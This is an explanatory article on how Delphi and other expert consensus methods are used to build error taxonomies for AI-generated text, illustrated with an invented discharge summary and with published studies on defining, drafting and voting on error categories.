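# Expert consensus methods for building error taxonomies of AI-generated text

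## What an error taxonomy is and why experts are asked to agree on one

An error taxonomy is an organised set of defined categories for the mistakes in a text. Researchers, developers and hospitals use these taxonomies to check AI-generated text. Reviewers mark each mistake and assign it a category, and the counts show how often a system makes each kind of mistake. Because the counts depend on which categories the taxonomy contains, its developers often show a draft to a panel of experts and keep what the panel agrees on. They usually use a form of the Delphi process, in which panellists answer an anonymous questionnaire several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Most of the published experience comes from medicine.

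Suppose a language model writes the following discharge summary, the note a hospital sends to a patient's family doctor. The patient and the text are invented.

> Mrs A, 71, came in with pneumonia of the right lower lobe and had three days of intravenous ceftriaxone. A repeat chest X-ray before discharge showed that the infection had cleared. She goes home on amoxicillin for four more days and continues apixaban 5 mg once daily for atrial fibrillation.

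The hospital record shows three mistakes in the summary. Mrs A takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, twice a day, so the summary halves her dose. Her X-ray, taken on admission, was never repeated. The radiologist who read it saw a nodule in the left lung and asked for a CT scan, but the summary omits this.

Suppose a pharmacist and a family doctor review the text without a shared list of error types. The pharmacist counts two errors, the dose and the X-ray. She also noticed the missing nodule, but she counts only false statements as errors and treats omissions as a matter of completeness. The family doctor counts four errors: the dose, the missing nodule, the X-ray that never took place, and the result reported from it. Both read carefully and saw the same problems. But if a hospital compared two AI systems by giving one system's output to the pharmacist and the other's to the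 family doctor, it could conclude that one system makes twice as many mistakes as the other, even if the two had written identical summaries.

### Categories, criteria and severity

An error category is one kind of mistake, with a definition and rules for what it includes and excludes. For example, "wrong medication detail" might include any dose, frequency or route that differs from the record. It might exclude drugs the patient does not take, which would go under "fabricated content". Another rule could settle the dispute over the X-ray by counting an invented test and its invented result as one error. "Omission" is harder to define because every summary leaves out most of the record. The category is only useful once someone has written down which omissions count as errors.

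A quality criterion is a property on which a reviewer rates the text as a whole, such as accuracy, completeness or clarity. The pharmacist might give Mrs A's summary three out of five for completeness, but that score isn't tied to any specific place in the text, and a developer who reads it does not learn that a nodule is missing. Criteria are quick to apply, and they pick up faults that cannot be traced to a single phrase, such as poor organisation. Many published panels in medicine have produced criteria rather than error categories. The two are easy to confuse because a word like "accuracy" can name either a rating scale or a group of errors. Few experts would vote against accuracy as a criterion, but even a unanimous vote for it would not settle the disagreement between the pharmacist and the family doctor.

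Severity is a grade for how much harm an error could do, and reviewers record it separately from the category. Half the intended dose of apixaban leaves Mrs A with less protection against a stroke. Halving the dose of a mild skin cream would belong to the same category but would hardly matter. Reviewers who combine severity and category can't tell whether a new version of a system makes fewer medication mistakes or only milder ones.

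### Where the Delphi process comes from

*Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) traces the Delphi method to a project that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, conceived in 1948 to help the US Air Force predict the effect of technology on warfare. The project was meant to use expert consensus where there was no empirical evidence. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the method's distinctive feature, repeated questioning with feedback, in 1953.

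heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts one of their early exercises, in which seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Further rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360, an estimate that has never been tested.

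In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, the first paper about Delphi to appear in a journal, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Many doctors and health researchers later adopted it. Of the 19,831 Delphi articles that Khodyakov and colleagues found, 65% appeared in medical journals.

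Writers now usually list four features of the Delphi method. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three because it counts the repeated rounds as part of the feedback.

- **Anonymity.** Panellists answer separately and do not know who gave which answer. Dalkey wanted to weaken the pull of dominant individuals, having noted that how much people talk in a meeting has very little to do with how much they know. A RAND manual by Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, adds that people find it easier to change an answer when they lose no face by it.
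- **Repeated rounds.** Panellists answer at least twice, so that they can revise.
- **Controlled feedback.** Between rounds the steering group, meaning the organisers who write the questionnaires, sends each panellist a summary of the votes and usually of the comments. Dalkey saw this as a filter against talk that serves the interests of individuals or of the group and does nothing for the problem.
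- **Statistical summary.** The group's answer is a figure that the steering group computes from everyone's final votes, such as the median or the share of panellists who rate an item above a certain point. Nobody has to give in. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, called a spread of opinions on the final round "the normal outcome".

### From forecasts to definitions

Early researchers could test the method because they asked questions with known answers. In 1968 Dalkey and his team gave students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The answers started far apart and drew together over the rounds, and more often than not the group's median also moved closer to the truth. In a separate comparison with ten graduate students, groups that worked by questionnaire were closer to the right answer on 13 questions,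 and groups that talked face to face were closer on 7. Dalkey acknowledged that this difference was not statistically significant on its own.

It is less clear which part of the procedure made the answers more accurate. In an exercise described in Dalkey's 1967 paper, a control group answered again without feedback and ended up about as accurate as the group that had received it. In the later experiments, people who answered again without feedback did not improve.

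Those experiments also showed that agreement is only a weak sign of accuracy. On average, the median was further from the correct figure when the answers to a question were more spread out, but the correlation across individual questions was only 0.26. The errors were also larger than chance variation between people would explain, which means the students shared a bias, and a group with a shared bias can agree on a wrong number.

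The answer to an almanac question can be looked up, and a forecast of the world's population in 1990 could be checked once that year came. A panel's decision about whether a missing lung nodule counts as an error in a discharge summary cannot be checked in either way. Dalkey wrote that on material nobody can check, "all we can say is that opinions do converge". Anyone who builds a taxonomy by Delphi is working with such material.

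Dalkey did not think this made the exercise pointless. In 1969 he discussed value judgments, the closest thing in his work to deciding what should count as an error. He observed that managers who draw up a company's objectives would not accept that any other list is just as good, so they behave as if a correct answer existed. If one does exist, some testable consequences should follow. Individual answers should cluster in some reasonable pattern rather than scatter evenly or split into two camps, and they should converge after feedback. Two similar panels working separately should also reach similar judgments.

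Convergence is the weakest of these tests for a taxonomy, since people also converge because they want to fit in or finish. Comparing two panels is a much stricter test, but a project with only one panel cannot do it.

### Other ways to reach a group decision

Delphi is one of several formal consensus methods. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998) defines these as methods whose structure, process and output are explicit from the start. Published studies often mix them under the name "modified Delphi", which covers any departure from the classic form, such as starting from a prepared list or adding a meeting.

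In the nominal group technique, participants sit together and each writes down ideas. A moderator goes around the table, taking one idea at a time until all of them are listed. The group then discusses the ideas, and each person ranks or rates them individually. This method is suited to finding candidate categories, though everyone can see who proposed what.

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which dates from the mid-1980s, uses expert panels to judge whether a medical procedure does more good than harm for a particular type of patient. Panellists read a review of the evidence, rate each case from 1 to 9 at home, meet for a day or two to discuss the ratings, and rate again. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, object to calling it a consensus method, because its purpose is to detect whether experts agree and no one pushes them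 to. The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding. They also cite a study that resembles Dalkey's test of similar panels. Three panels that rated hysterectomy agreed with one another less than three panels that rated procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, where the evidence was much stronger. If the same pattern holds for error categories, where panels have little evidence, the results will depend a good deal on who sits on the panel.

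A consensus meeting aims to produce a text that everyone accepts. The US National Institutes of Health organises conferences where doctors, researchers and consumers hear from experts and advocates, and each conference continues until the participants agree on a written statement. The risk for a taxonomy is that people may agree most easily on a definition vague enough for each of them to interpret differently.

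A single vote takes the least effort, and it works better for numerical estimates than one might expect. Dalkey compared questionnaires with discussion and concluded that the median of anonymous opening guesses would have been more accurate than the consensus groups reached by talking. Fitch and colleagues respond that a good moderator can largely control the bias of face-to-face groups. Definitions give a further reason to hold more than one vote, because panellists may misread a draft category. After a single vote, their misreading stays in the result, and the steering group cannot rewrite the category and ask again. Khodyakov (2023) notes that panellists often want to discuss their differences, and describes ExpertLens, an online system in which they do so anonymously on a moderated message board.

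### What "agreement" can mean

A team that reports that its taxonomy rests on agreement may mean any of three things. The first is that panellists agreed a category belongs in the list, for example if eleven of twelve experts voted to include "omission of a finding that needs follow-up". The second is that annotators, the people who apply the list to real text, independently put the same label on the same passage, so that the pharmacist and the family doctor would both mark the missing nodule and both call it an omission. Statistical measures of this kind of agreement allow for matches that happen by chance. The third is that the labels correspond to real harm, so that patients whose summaries carry this label miss more scans than other patients.

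Agreement among panellists, agreement among annotators and relevance to patient harm do not guarantee one another. A panel can vote unanimously to include "clinically important omission" while annotators disagree about which omissions are important. Annotators can also agree almost perfectly on misspelt words that mislead nobody. The votes in a Delphi process are evidence only of agreement among panellists. Testing whether annotators agree requires having them apply the list to real summaries, and assessing harm requires tracing what happened to the patients.

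Researchers usually turn to an expert panel because they have no gold standard, or trusted reference, against which to check the answer. Fitch and colleagues justify the appropriateness method on the grounds that randomised trials are often missing, or not detailed enough to cover the range of patients in ordinary practice, and doctors have to decide regardless. The RAND manual by Khodyakov and colleagues likewise recommends Delphi where expert opinion is the only source of evidence, and for complex issues with no right or wrong answers.

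That is a fair argument, but it covers only part of what taxonomy panels vote on. Researchers can count how often language models invent tests, run a small trial to see whether two reviewers apply a definition consistently, and look for traces of harm in patients' records. On these questions, a vote is a temporary substitute for evidence that someone could collect. But when experts decide what reviewers should count as a mistake, they are setting the standard themselves, and a careful record of who agreed to it and how is about as much support as it can have.

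Building a taxonomy in this way usually involves the following steps:

1. The steering group drafts candidate categories from earlier lists and from mistakes in real AI-written text.
2. It recruits a panel of people who know the subject and the readers of the text.
3. Before the first vote it fixes the consensus threshold, the rule for when an item counts as agreed.
4. Panellists rate the categories and comment on them over two or more rounds, and the steering group revises the wording in between.
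5. The steering group decides what to do with categories that still divide the panel, and reports the division.
6. The panel agrees on grades of severity, separate from the categories.
7. The steering group writes a codebook with definitions, boundary rules and examples. Annotators apply it independently to real text, and where their labels diverge the steering group goes back to the definitions.

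## Drafting the candidate categories before the first vote

Before the steering group lists any categories, it has to decide who will read the text, what reviewers should check it against and how much text each label should cover. Part of the dispute over Mrs A's discharge summary arose because these points had not been decided.

### The reference truth and the reader

*Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation* (Huidrom, 2025), a doctoral thesis on errors of meaning, separates two kinds of writing task. In input-controlled generation, a source determines what the output should contain, as when translating a text or summarizing a hospital record. An error is then a mismatch between source and output, whether or not the statement is true. In free text generation, a prompt only guides the output, and it is much less clear what counts as an error.

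A summary can match its source and still be wrong. If a doctor had mistyped Mrs A's apixaban dose as once daily in the hospital record, her summary would agree with the record, but the pharmacist would still object. Huidrom's taxonomy has a category for errors that come from the input. A steering group could instead tell reviewers to label only departures from the record. Either rule works if reviewers get it in writing.

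Whether an added sentence counts as an error depends on the document's intended reader. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) studied documents that explain to patients the decisions of a molecular tumour board, a meeting of specialists who recommend cancer treatment based on a tumour's genetic changes. Earlier schemes for marking errors in summaries, translations and clinical notes treat anything beyond the source as an error. That rule would penalise a sentence explaining what a mutation is, which the patient needs but the board's technical protocol has no reason to contain.

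The team therefore wrote its own taxonomy, without a Delphi process. It has four error types: factual, omission, noise (unnecessary or misleading content) and language. Each error also gets a scope. Internal errors concern the content of the source document, and external errors concern general medical knowledge. Severity is a separate label. If the same rules governed a letter to Mrs A herself, reviewers might label it like this:

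| What the letter contains | Label |
|---|---|
| "Apixaban makes clots less likely, which helps protect you from a stroke." | No error |
| The name apixaban, with no word on what it does | External omission |
| "Apixaban is an antibiotic." | External factual error |
| A paragraph on the history of blood thinners | External noise |
| Apixaban once daily | Internal factual error |
| Nothing about the lung nodule | Internal omission |

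In the summary for her family doctor, the explanation in the first row would be noise, and leaving it out would be correct.

A language model wrote two documents for each of 25 cases, one with an expert's text in the prompt as an example and one without. Seven cancer specialists then applied the taxonomy to the 50 documents. Among the errors assigned a scope, 12% were external without the example and 37% with it, although the study was too small to establish a difference. A scheme that counts every addition as an error would have counted the useful explanations as errors along with the faulty ones.

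A study protocol for AI-written discharge documents, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, is stricter, although its documents are also meant for patients. One of its seven error categories is hallucination, defined as content that the source documents do not support. The examples are all clinical claims, such as unsupported diagnoses, so reviewers might let a helpful explanation pass, although the definition makes no exception for explanations.

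### How much text gets one label

The sentence about Mrs A's repeat X-ray contains an invented test and an invented result. Reviewers who label sentences would probably count one error there, and reviewers who label individual claims would count two.

Labelling small units of text preserves more information than labelling large ones. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with their errors marked, labels spans of words because one answer can contain several kinds of error, such as a wrong name and a made-up source. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, annotators labelled whole sentences, so the researchers could not tell afterwards which expression had prompted a label. They suggest marking spans instead.

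The drawback is that people often mark different words. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured the overlap between the spans that human annotators marked, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical marks). The best result was 0.51. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of human annotators reached 0.34 at best, and about 0.20 when a match also required the same error type. Some of this disagreement may be about where a mistake begins and ends, which matters little if the goal is only to count mistakes.

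Omissions raise a different problem because there are no words to mark. Huidrom has annotators place an empty mark roughly where the missing content would go and link it to the source passage. Pakull and colleagues instead have annotators record errors by paragraph, with several allowed in each. Working by paragraph is probably safer for a discharge summary, unless developers need to know exactly which words are wrong.

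### Borrowing from published taxonomies

The easiest way to find candidate categories is to take them from existing error schemes. In *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, Huidrom and Belz (2023) examined how far such schemes agree. According to Huidrom's thesis, they compared 15 schemes published up to 2022, ten from machine translation and the rest from summarisation and data-to-text generation. The smallest scheme had five error types and the largest had 45.

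They set aside errors of form, such as grammar, and categories closely tied to one task, such as missing information about a programming language. Then they grouped categories that described the same thing under different names, which left 40 error types on four levels. Merging near matches as well reduced these to 15 types on three levels.

At the top level Huidrom and Belz found "virtually complete agreement" that errors of content divide into omission, addition and substitution. Huidrom defines each by its repair:

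- **Omission:** the output lacks something it should contain, and adding text fixes it. Mrs A's nodule is an example.
- **Addition:** the output contains something with no counterpart in the source, and removing text fixes it. The repeat X-ray belongs here.
- **Substitution:** the output tries to convey something from the source and gets it wrong, so that replacing text fixes it. The apixaban dose is a substitution.

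The schemes differed more in their lower-level categories. One scheme for data-to-text systems has categories for wrong numbers, wrong names and wrong words, among others. A scheme for summaries classifies errors by whether they occur in a noun phrase or in a predicate.

The schemes' agreement on the top-level headings of omission, addition and substitution is weaker evidence than it seems. No panel voted on the headings, and the schemes are not independent, because several adapt the same translation framework and one extends another on the list. Huidrom and Belz added the general heading for substitution themselves, to make the taxonomy complete and balanced, and one of the 15 schemes treats omission and addition as a single type. The three headings also cover almost every possible content error, since nearly all such errors involve missing, extra or incorrect content. A steering group can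 safely borrow them, but the panel still has most of its decisions to make, such as which omissions count in a summary. Huidrom acknowledges that this judgement differs from task to task.

When the steering group borrows categories from existing schemes, the names are a poor guide to which errors the categories cover. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of research on detecting hallucinations, found much the same error under "conflict" in one scheme, "contradictory hallucination" in another and "unwanted intrinsic" in a third. Researchers also use the same name for different errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that they have no agreed definition of "hallucination", and that the share of papers that define it has fallen since 2021. Some use the word for any content unfaithful to a source, while others reserve it for false statements that a model makes with unwarranted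 confidence. The steering group should therefore copy each category's definition along with its name, and compare the definitions.

Published lists also miss errors particular to a field. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools that answer questions about documents for journalists, started from a general taxonomy of hallucinations. Most errors that did not fit it ended up under "miscellaneous", and the researcher had to re-examine them to develop categories specific to journalism.

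### Coding real output with experts

A steering group can also draft categories from the generated text itself. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy this way for systems that answer questions about scientific papers. Their team included three experienced scientists, a language technology developer and a human-computer interaction researcher.

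Two of the scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a system built on Mixtral, a small open-weight model, answered them. The scientists commented on every answer. They and the developer then went through the comments line by line and gave each point a short descriptive code (open coding). Each scientist coded the answers to their own questions, and the developer coded all 68.

The scientists and the developer produced 49 codes. They shared 20 of these, while 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. They differed, for example, on an answer about how engineers had tested a microphone array. The developer noted that it lacked detail and crucial information. One scientist saw that it left out the main test, which came first and had taught the engineers the most, and added a code for an error of chronology.

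The scientists contributed less than the count of 15 suggests. At least four of their codes were praise, such as "complete" and "thorough", and three were variants of "misleading", which the team later dropped. Only the developer coded "missed main point" and "ignored whole section", which one might have expected from the scientists. Each side caught things the other missed, which is a reason to include both when drafting the categories, whatever the make-up of the later panel.

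In three two-hour meetings, the whole team grouped the codes into 20 error patterns under seven headings: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures.

To check the result, the team recruited ten more scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, who wrote 120 questions about their own papers and commented freely on the answers. All seven headings appeared again. The match is encouraging but not fully independent, because the same team coded the new comments and reused its existing codes where they fitted. The study also did not include a vote on the categories.

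Some of the new questions also had no answer in the papers. The system was instructed to use only the papers, but it drew on its general knowledge to answer them. A reference truth that seems settled can therefore prove inadequate when new users arrive.

The choice of texts also affects which errors make the list. Omissions made up 44% of the errors in answers about procedures, while questions that needed a calculation produced an unusually high share of system failures. These figures are rough because there were only nine procedure questions and five calculation questions. Still, a steering group that codes only discharge summaries of simple pneumonia cases is likely to miss the errors that appear when a patient has six diagnoses.

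### Letting a language model read the first thousand

Sixty-eight answers is a small sample if the important errors are rare. An error that occurs in one in 200 texts has about a 29% chance of appearing at least once among 68 texts, and a 99% chance among 1,000. Few experts have time to code 1,000 texts, so some teams have a language model do most of the reading.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) drafted candidate error categories for AI-written replies to patients' messages to their doctors. Physicians and researchers first brainstormed a seed list of 37 error codes. OpenAI's o3-mini then read 1,000 cases, each containing the patient's message, the AI draft and the reply the clinician finally sent. It labelled errors with the existing codes and proposed a new code whenever none fitted.

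The model proposed 13 new codes. A physician reviewed them alongside the originals, merged duplicates, split codes that were too broad and reorganised the list. The process also included coding 100 messages by hand. The final taxonomy had 59 codes, so at least nine of the additions came from the human revision.

The clinician's final reply was useful because it showed what a professional had changed. But the seed list probably limited what the model could find. A model that proposes a new code only when no existing one fits will tend to put unfamiliar errors into familiar categories, as a person would.

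A model may also identify different problems from those a doctor would. After the taxonomy was finished, a physician labelled a separate set of 100 messages, and Chen and colleagues compared the labels with those of an automatic checker. The basic version of the checker recorded problems of communication and readability 37 times, and the physician recorded them 16 times. For clinical reasoning, the checker recorded problems 43 times and the physician 54 times. This comparison tested how the categories were applied, and nobody has shown that the same leaning affects which categories a model proposes. If it does, a list drafted by a model will have many categories for tone and few for medicine, and a physician who only reviews the model's suggestions will not see what is missing. Coding a sample by hand before looking at the model's proposals would give some protection against this.

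### Writing a definition that reviewers can apply

The steering group now has many overlapping candidates and must turn them into categories that two reviewers would apply the same way.

Each mistake should fit one category. Huidrom's definition of substitution rules out counting the same mistake as an omission plus an addition. Otherwise, a reviewer could record two errors in Mrs A's summary, the omission of "twice daily" and the addition of "once daily". One answer may contain several mistakes, so Martin-Boyle and colleagues allowed several codes for each answer.

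Where two categories overlap, the codebook needs a rule for choosing between them. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, annotators must, for example, label a miscalculation that leads to a wrong final answer as a calculation error, not a factual error. If a mistake still fits two codes, they must refine the definitions or create a new code. Pakull and colleagues put such rules into a decision tree, which their annotators could consult throughout.

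A category should describe what is wrong with the text rather than what the mistake might lead to. Martin-Boyle and colleagues removed "misleading" from their list because it describes a consequence that many kinds of error can have. All three mistakes in Mrs A's summary are misleading, so a developer could not tell from a count of misleading passages which of them to fix. "Unsafe" also describes a consequence, and the severity grade already covers it.

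Causes do not belong in the categories either, because reviewers usually cannot see them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues included some causes under a heading for system failures, such as the software failing to retrieve the right passage. They had to leave that heading out of the checklist for the ten scientists, who could not be expected to recognise such failures. The tumour-board study identified causes separately. The specialists marked critical errors in the documents, and the researchers afterwards traced 18 of these marks to content that the model had copied from the example in its prompt, including a drug that was wrong for the patient.

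Most of the remaining work goes into boundaries. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses a codebook format from political science in which every category has rules for what counts, rules for what does not, and a list of tricky cases. The exclusions keep neighbouring categories from leaking into one another. An entry for Mrs A's missing nodule could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
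|---|---|
| Name | Omitted follow-up finding |
| Definition | The record contains a finding that needs action after discharge, and the summary leaves out the finding or the action. |
| Include | Results, scans and referrals that a clinician has asked someone to follow up |
| Exclude | Normal results; problems the hospital has already dealt with; follow-up that appears with a wrong date or place, which goes under "wrong follow-up detail" |
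| Tricky case | The summary mentions the nodule but not the CT scan. Count it here, because the family doctor would not know that a scan is due. |
| Example | The summary mentions neither Mrs A's nodule nor the scan. Count one error. |

Candidate categories can be finer than the available cases justify. Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate a gap in a timeline, which is an omission, from events in the wrong order, which they class as a failure to combine information. The distinction is sound, but one of the ten scientists recorded a gap and none recorded a wrong order. A steering group might reasonably merge such categories until it finds enough cases in the texts to justify both.

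Every list also needs an "other" category for unforeseen errors, and its definition tends to be the weakest. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on codebooks for language-model annotators, warns that labellers can overuse or underuse a category defined mainly by what it excludes. To tell a bad definition from a labeller's mistake, it suggests reading five to ten of the affected texts alongside the written rules for each recurring disagreement. If the rules clearly support one label, the labeller made a mistake, but if they are incomplete or ambiguous, the codebook needs repair. Two members of the steering group could do this with a handful of summaries before any panellist sees the draft.

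### Asking the panel openly or showing it a list

In the first round of a classic Delphi process, the experts answer open questions instead of reviewing a draft, and the organisers turn the answers into items for the second round. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, for example, 20 panellists answered 11 open questions about how people assess the safety of digital mental health programmes. Two researchers coded the answers separately, compared results and agreed on 64 items. These items concerned safety assessment, but the procedure would be the same for error categories.

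Many organisers skip the open first round, in which panellists suggest items themselves. Homberg (2026), in *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research*, notes that researchers in that field rarely use one and more often write the items in advance. This saves time, and finished items show experts what sort of suggestion the organisers want. MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, cite a review in which 48% of Delphi studies had left out the open round. They warn that practitioners' ideas are the most likely to get lost, because much of what they know has never reached the literature. The protocol *Investigating the Ethical and Data Governance Issues of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* uses open questions because a ready-made list may lead panellists to put the organisers' concerns ahead of their own.

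People answering an open question can also overlook errors, as the ten NASA scientists did. After commenting freely, each of them reviewed the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions based on the draft taxonomy. Only one had noticed invented citation details unprompted. With the checklist, eight more found them according to the paper's table, though its text lists only five. However, the checklist lacked three kinds of hallucination that the scientists had raised in their free comments: invented equations, false technical content and false background knowledge.

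The checklist always came second, so some of the gain may come from reading the answers twice. The scientists also found the checklist tiring. They had the texts in front of them, though, and panellists who answer an open Delphi question from memory would probably overlook more, so it makes sense to send them a few real outputs with the question.

The two approaches are easy to combine. In *Developing Standards for Rapid Evaluation and Appraisal Methods (STREAM)*, panellists rated the relevance of prepared statements, could comment on the wording of each, and could then add anything missing in a free-text box. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to agreeing on which outcomes clinical studies should measure, discusses where to put an open question like this. Asking it at the beginning captures what matters most to panellists before the list can influence them, and asking it at the end collects what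 the list left out. Researchers building an error taxonomy have reason to do both.

The handbook also tells organisers to decide in advance which suggestions will go forward to the second round. They might accept every new item, or only those that at least two panellists propose. The second rule keeps the questionnaire short but is risky for error categories. It would have excluded invented citations, which only one of the ten NASA scientists had noticed without help.

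## Choosing the panel

The steering group needs a panel to vote on the draft list. Two panels recruited in the same way can give quite different answers to the same questionnaire.

### Two panels, one questionnaire

For *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 clinicians, researchers and representatives of patient organisations from several countries. They split the panellists at random into two groups of 25 with a similar mix of professions. The panellists voted on 28 statements about RNA medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% of the votes were "agree" or "strongly agree".

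In the first round, both groups read the same statements under the same conditions and differed only in their members. One group passed 20 statements and the other passed 13. Every panellist votes on every statement, so a few strict people can lower the scores of many statements. The group that passed 13 was stricter overall, with an average score of 3.90 out of 5, against 4.24 for the other.

Nello and colleagues tested whether AI could rewrite statements between rounds. For the first group, human reviewers read the comments, went back to the references and redrafted the failed statements. For the second, an AI pipeline identified references panellists had suggested, summarised the supporting documents, retrieved relevant passages from a fixed library, and drafted new wording with citations and a log of changes. Two researchers checked the references, summaries and drafts before the panel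 saw anything. Panellists knew the study had a human arm and an AI arm, but not which one they were in.

| | Revised by people | Revised by AI with human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round one | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Failed and went to revision | 8 | 15 |
| Passed in round two | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

Nello and colleagues conclude that the pipeline nearly matched the human reviewers, which is a fair reading of the totals. They also write that it rescued a greater proportion of the failed statements, but by their own counts the AI arm gained 11 of a possible 15 statements (73%) and the human arm gained 6 of 8 (75%). Since the two arms had different panels and different revisers, the study can't separate the effect of the panels from that of the revisers. The team did not measure time or cost, so its claim that the pipeline reduces manual work is untested.

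The first round is the more useful result for anyone building a taxonomy. A steering group that held a single vote would have kept 20 categories with one panel and 13 with the other. The close result in round two is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the panels were by then reading different wording. Two panels could likewise both accept "omitted follow-up finding" while accepting different definitions of it.

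The statements concerned the development and regulation of medicines, and panels might be more or less consistent about error categories. A single pair of small groups also can't show whether a gap of seven statements is typical. Response was uneven too. Only 16 of the 25 panellists in the AI arm answered one statement on safety monitoring, which rose from 7 votes in favour to 12. That was exactly the 75% it needed to pass, but less than half of the whole group.

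An older experiment is closer to taxonomy work, because its panels decided what belongs in a definition. Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, randomly assigned 119 people to four panels of 19 to 40 members. Each panel rated the same 11 possible defining features of "continuous quality improvement", a label that hospitals and researchers use loosely for many kinds of programme. The panellists then saw their group's ratings, discussed them anonymously online and rated the features again. A feature counted as part of the definition if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it above 3 out of 5.

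All four panels agreed on only five of the 11 features, accepting three and rejecting two. Agreement between the panels was 0.36 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any value of 0.2 or higher, which is a generous standard.

In that study, discussion brought panellists closer to their own group's median in 36 of 43 comparisons. But the number of features whose status all four panels agreed on fell from seven before the discussion to five afterwards. With so few features, the drop may be chance. Still, it shows that a panel can become more united without getting any closer to what another panel would decide.

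Khodyakov and colleagues suggest keeping the features that all four panels endorsed, dropping those that none did, and discussing the rest further. A taxonomy project with 40 willing panellists could do this on a smaller scale. The steering group could split them at random into two panels, run the first round separately with each, and treat any category on which the panels differ as unsettled.

### Whose expertise

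Even panels drawn at random from the same pool disagree with each other, and panels with different backgrounds could disagree more. The table shows what each kind of panellist might contribute to a taxonomy for discharge summaries like Mrs A's, and what could go wrong with the taxonomy if that group dominated the vote.

| Panellist | What they know | If they dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists, such as pharmacists | That apixaban once daily is half the dose | Fine clinical distinctions, and little about whether the summary is usable |
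| Users of the text, such as family doctors | Which omissions lead to a missed scan | Complaints about length or layout treated as errors |
| Model developers | What models tend to invent, and which categories help to fix it | Categories based on causes that reviewers can't see |
| Linguists | Where two definitions overlap or a rule is ambiguous | Many categories for wording and few for medicine |
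| Patients and lay readers | What is unexplained or frightening | Wrong doses that nobody recognises |

The coding exercise by Martin-Boyle and colleagues is some evidence that a panel should include at least specialists and developers. Linguists could probably help as much by editing the definitions as by voting on them.

The RAND manual by Khodyakov and colleagues notes that Delphi organisers now look for knowledge gained from experience as well as technical knowledge, but practice is slower to change. *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels*, a review of 12 online panels, found clinicians on 11 of them and patients on five.

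If panel members are too alike, they will agree easily because of their similar circumstances rather than the merits of the question. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, call this artificial consensus and give the example of a panel drawn only from well-resourced settings. Suppose every family doctor on the panel can open the hospital's records online. They may see little harm in a summary that leaves out a lung nodule, since they would look up the X-ray report anyway. A doctor who has only the summary would judge the omission more harmful.

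Inviting a few outsiders does not solve this if the steering group pools all the votes. On a panel of 20 doctors and four patients, the doctors make up 83% and can pass any category at a 75% threshold, even if every patient opposes it. The steering group should count each group's votes separately as well.

Some panellists will also face questions they can't answer. Mrs A, for example, can't judge whether "wrong medication detail" should cover the route by which a drug is given. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, a Delphi on a reporting guideline, let participants mark an item "unable to score" and excluded those who did from the count for that item. Only three items in the second round received this response from more than 10% of participants.

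### A rubric built with lay participants

*Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a project that included lay people from the start. A team led by Bonnie Armstrong at Stanford University wanted a way to check AI-written versions of radiology reports before patients receive them. Nineteen people, including lay participants and specialists from several disciplines, developed a rubric through repeated surveys and workshops. The team published its results in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2026.

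The rubric has five attributes (clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity), each with three grades. These are quality criteria, not error categories. A report that gets the lowest grade on any attribute except verbosity counts as unsafe to send. Tone and certainty seem like concerns patients would raise, but finding out what the lay participants changed would require a second rubric written by radiologists alone.

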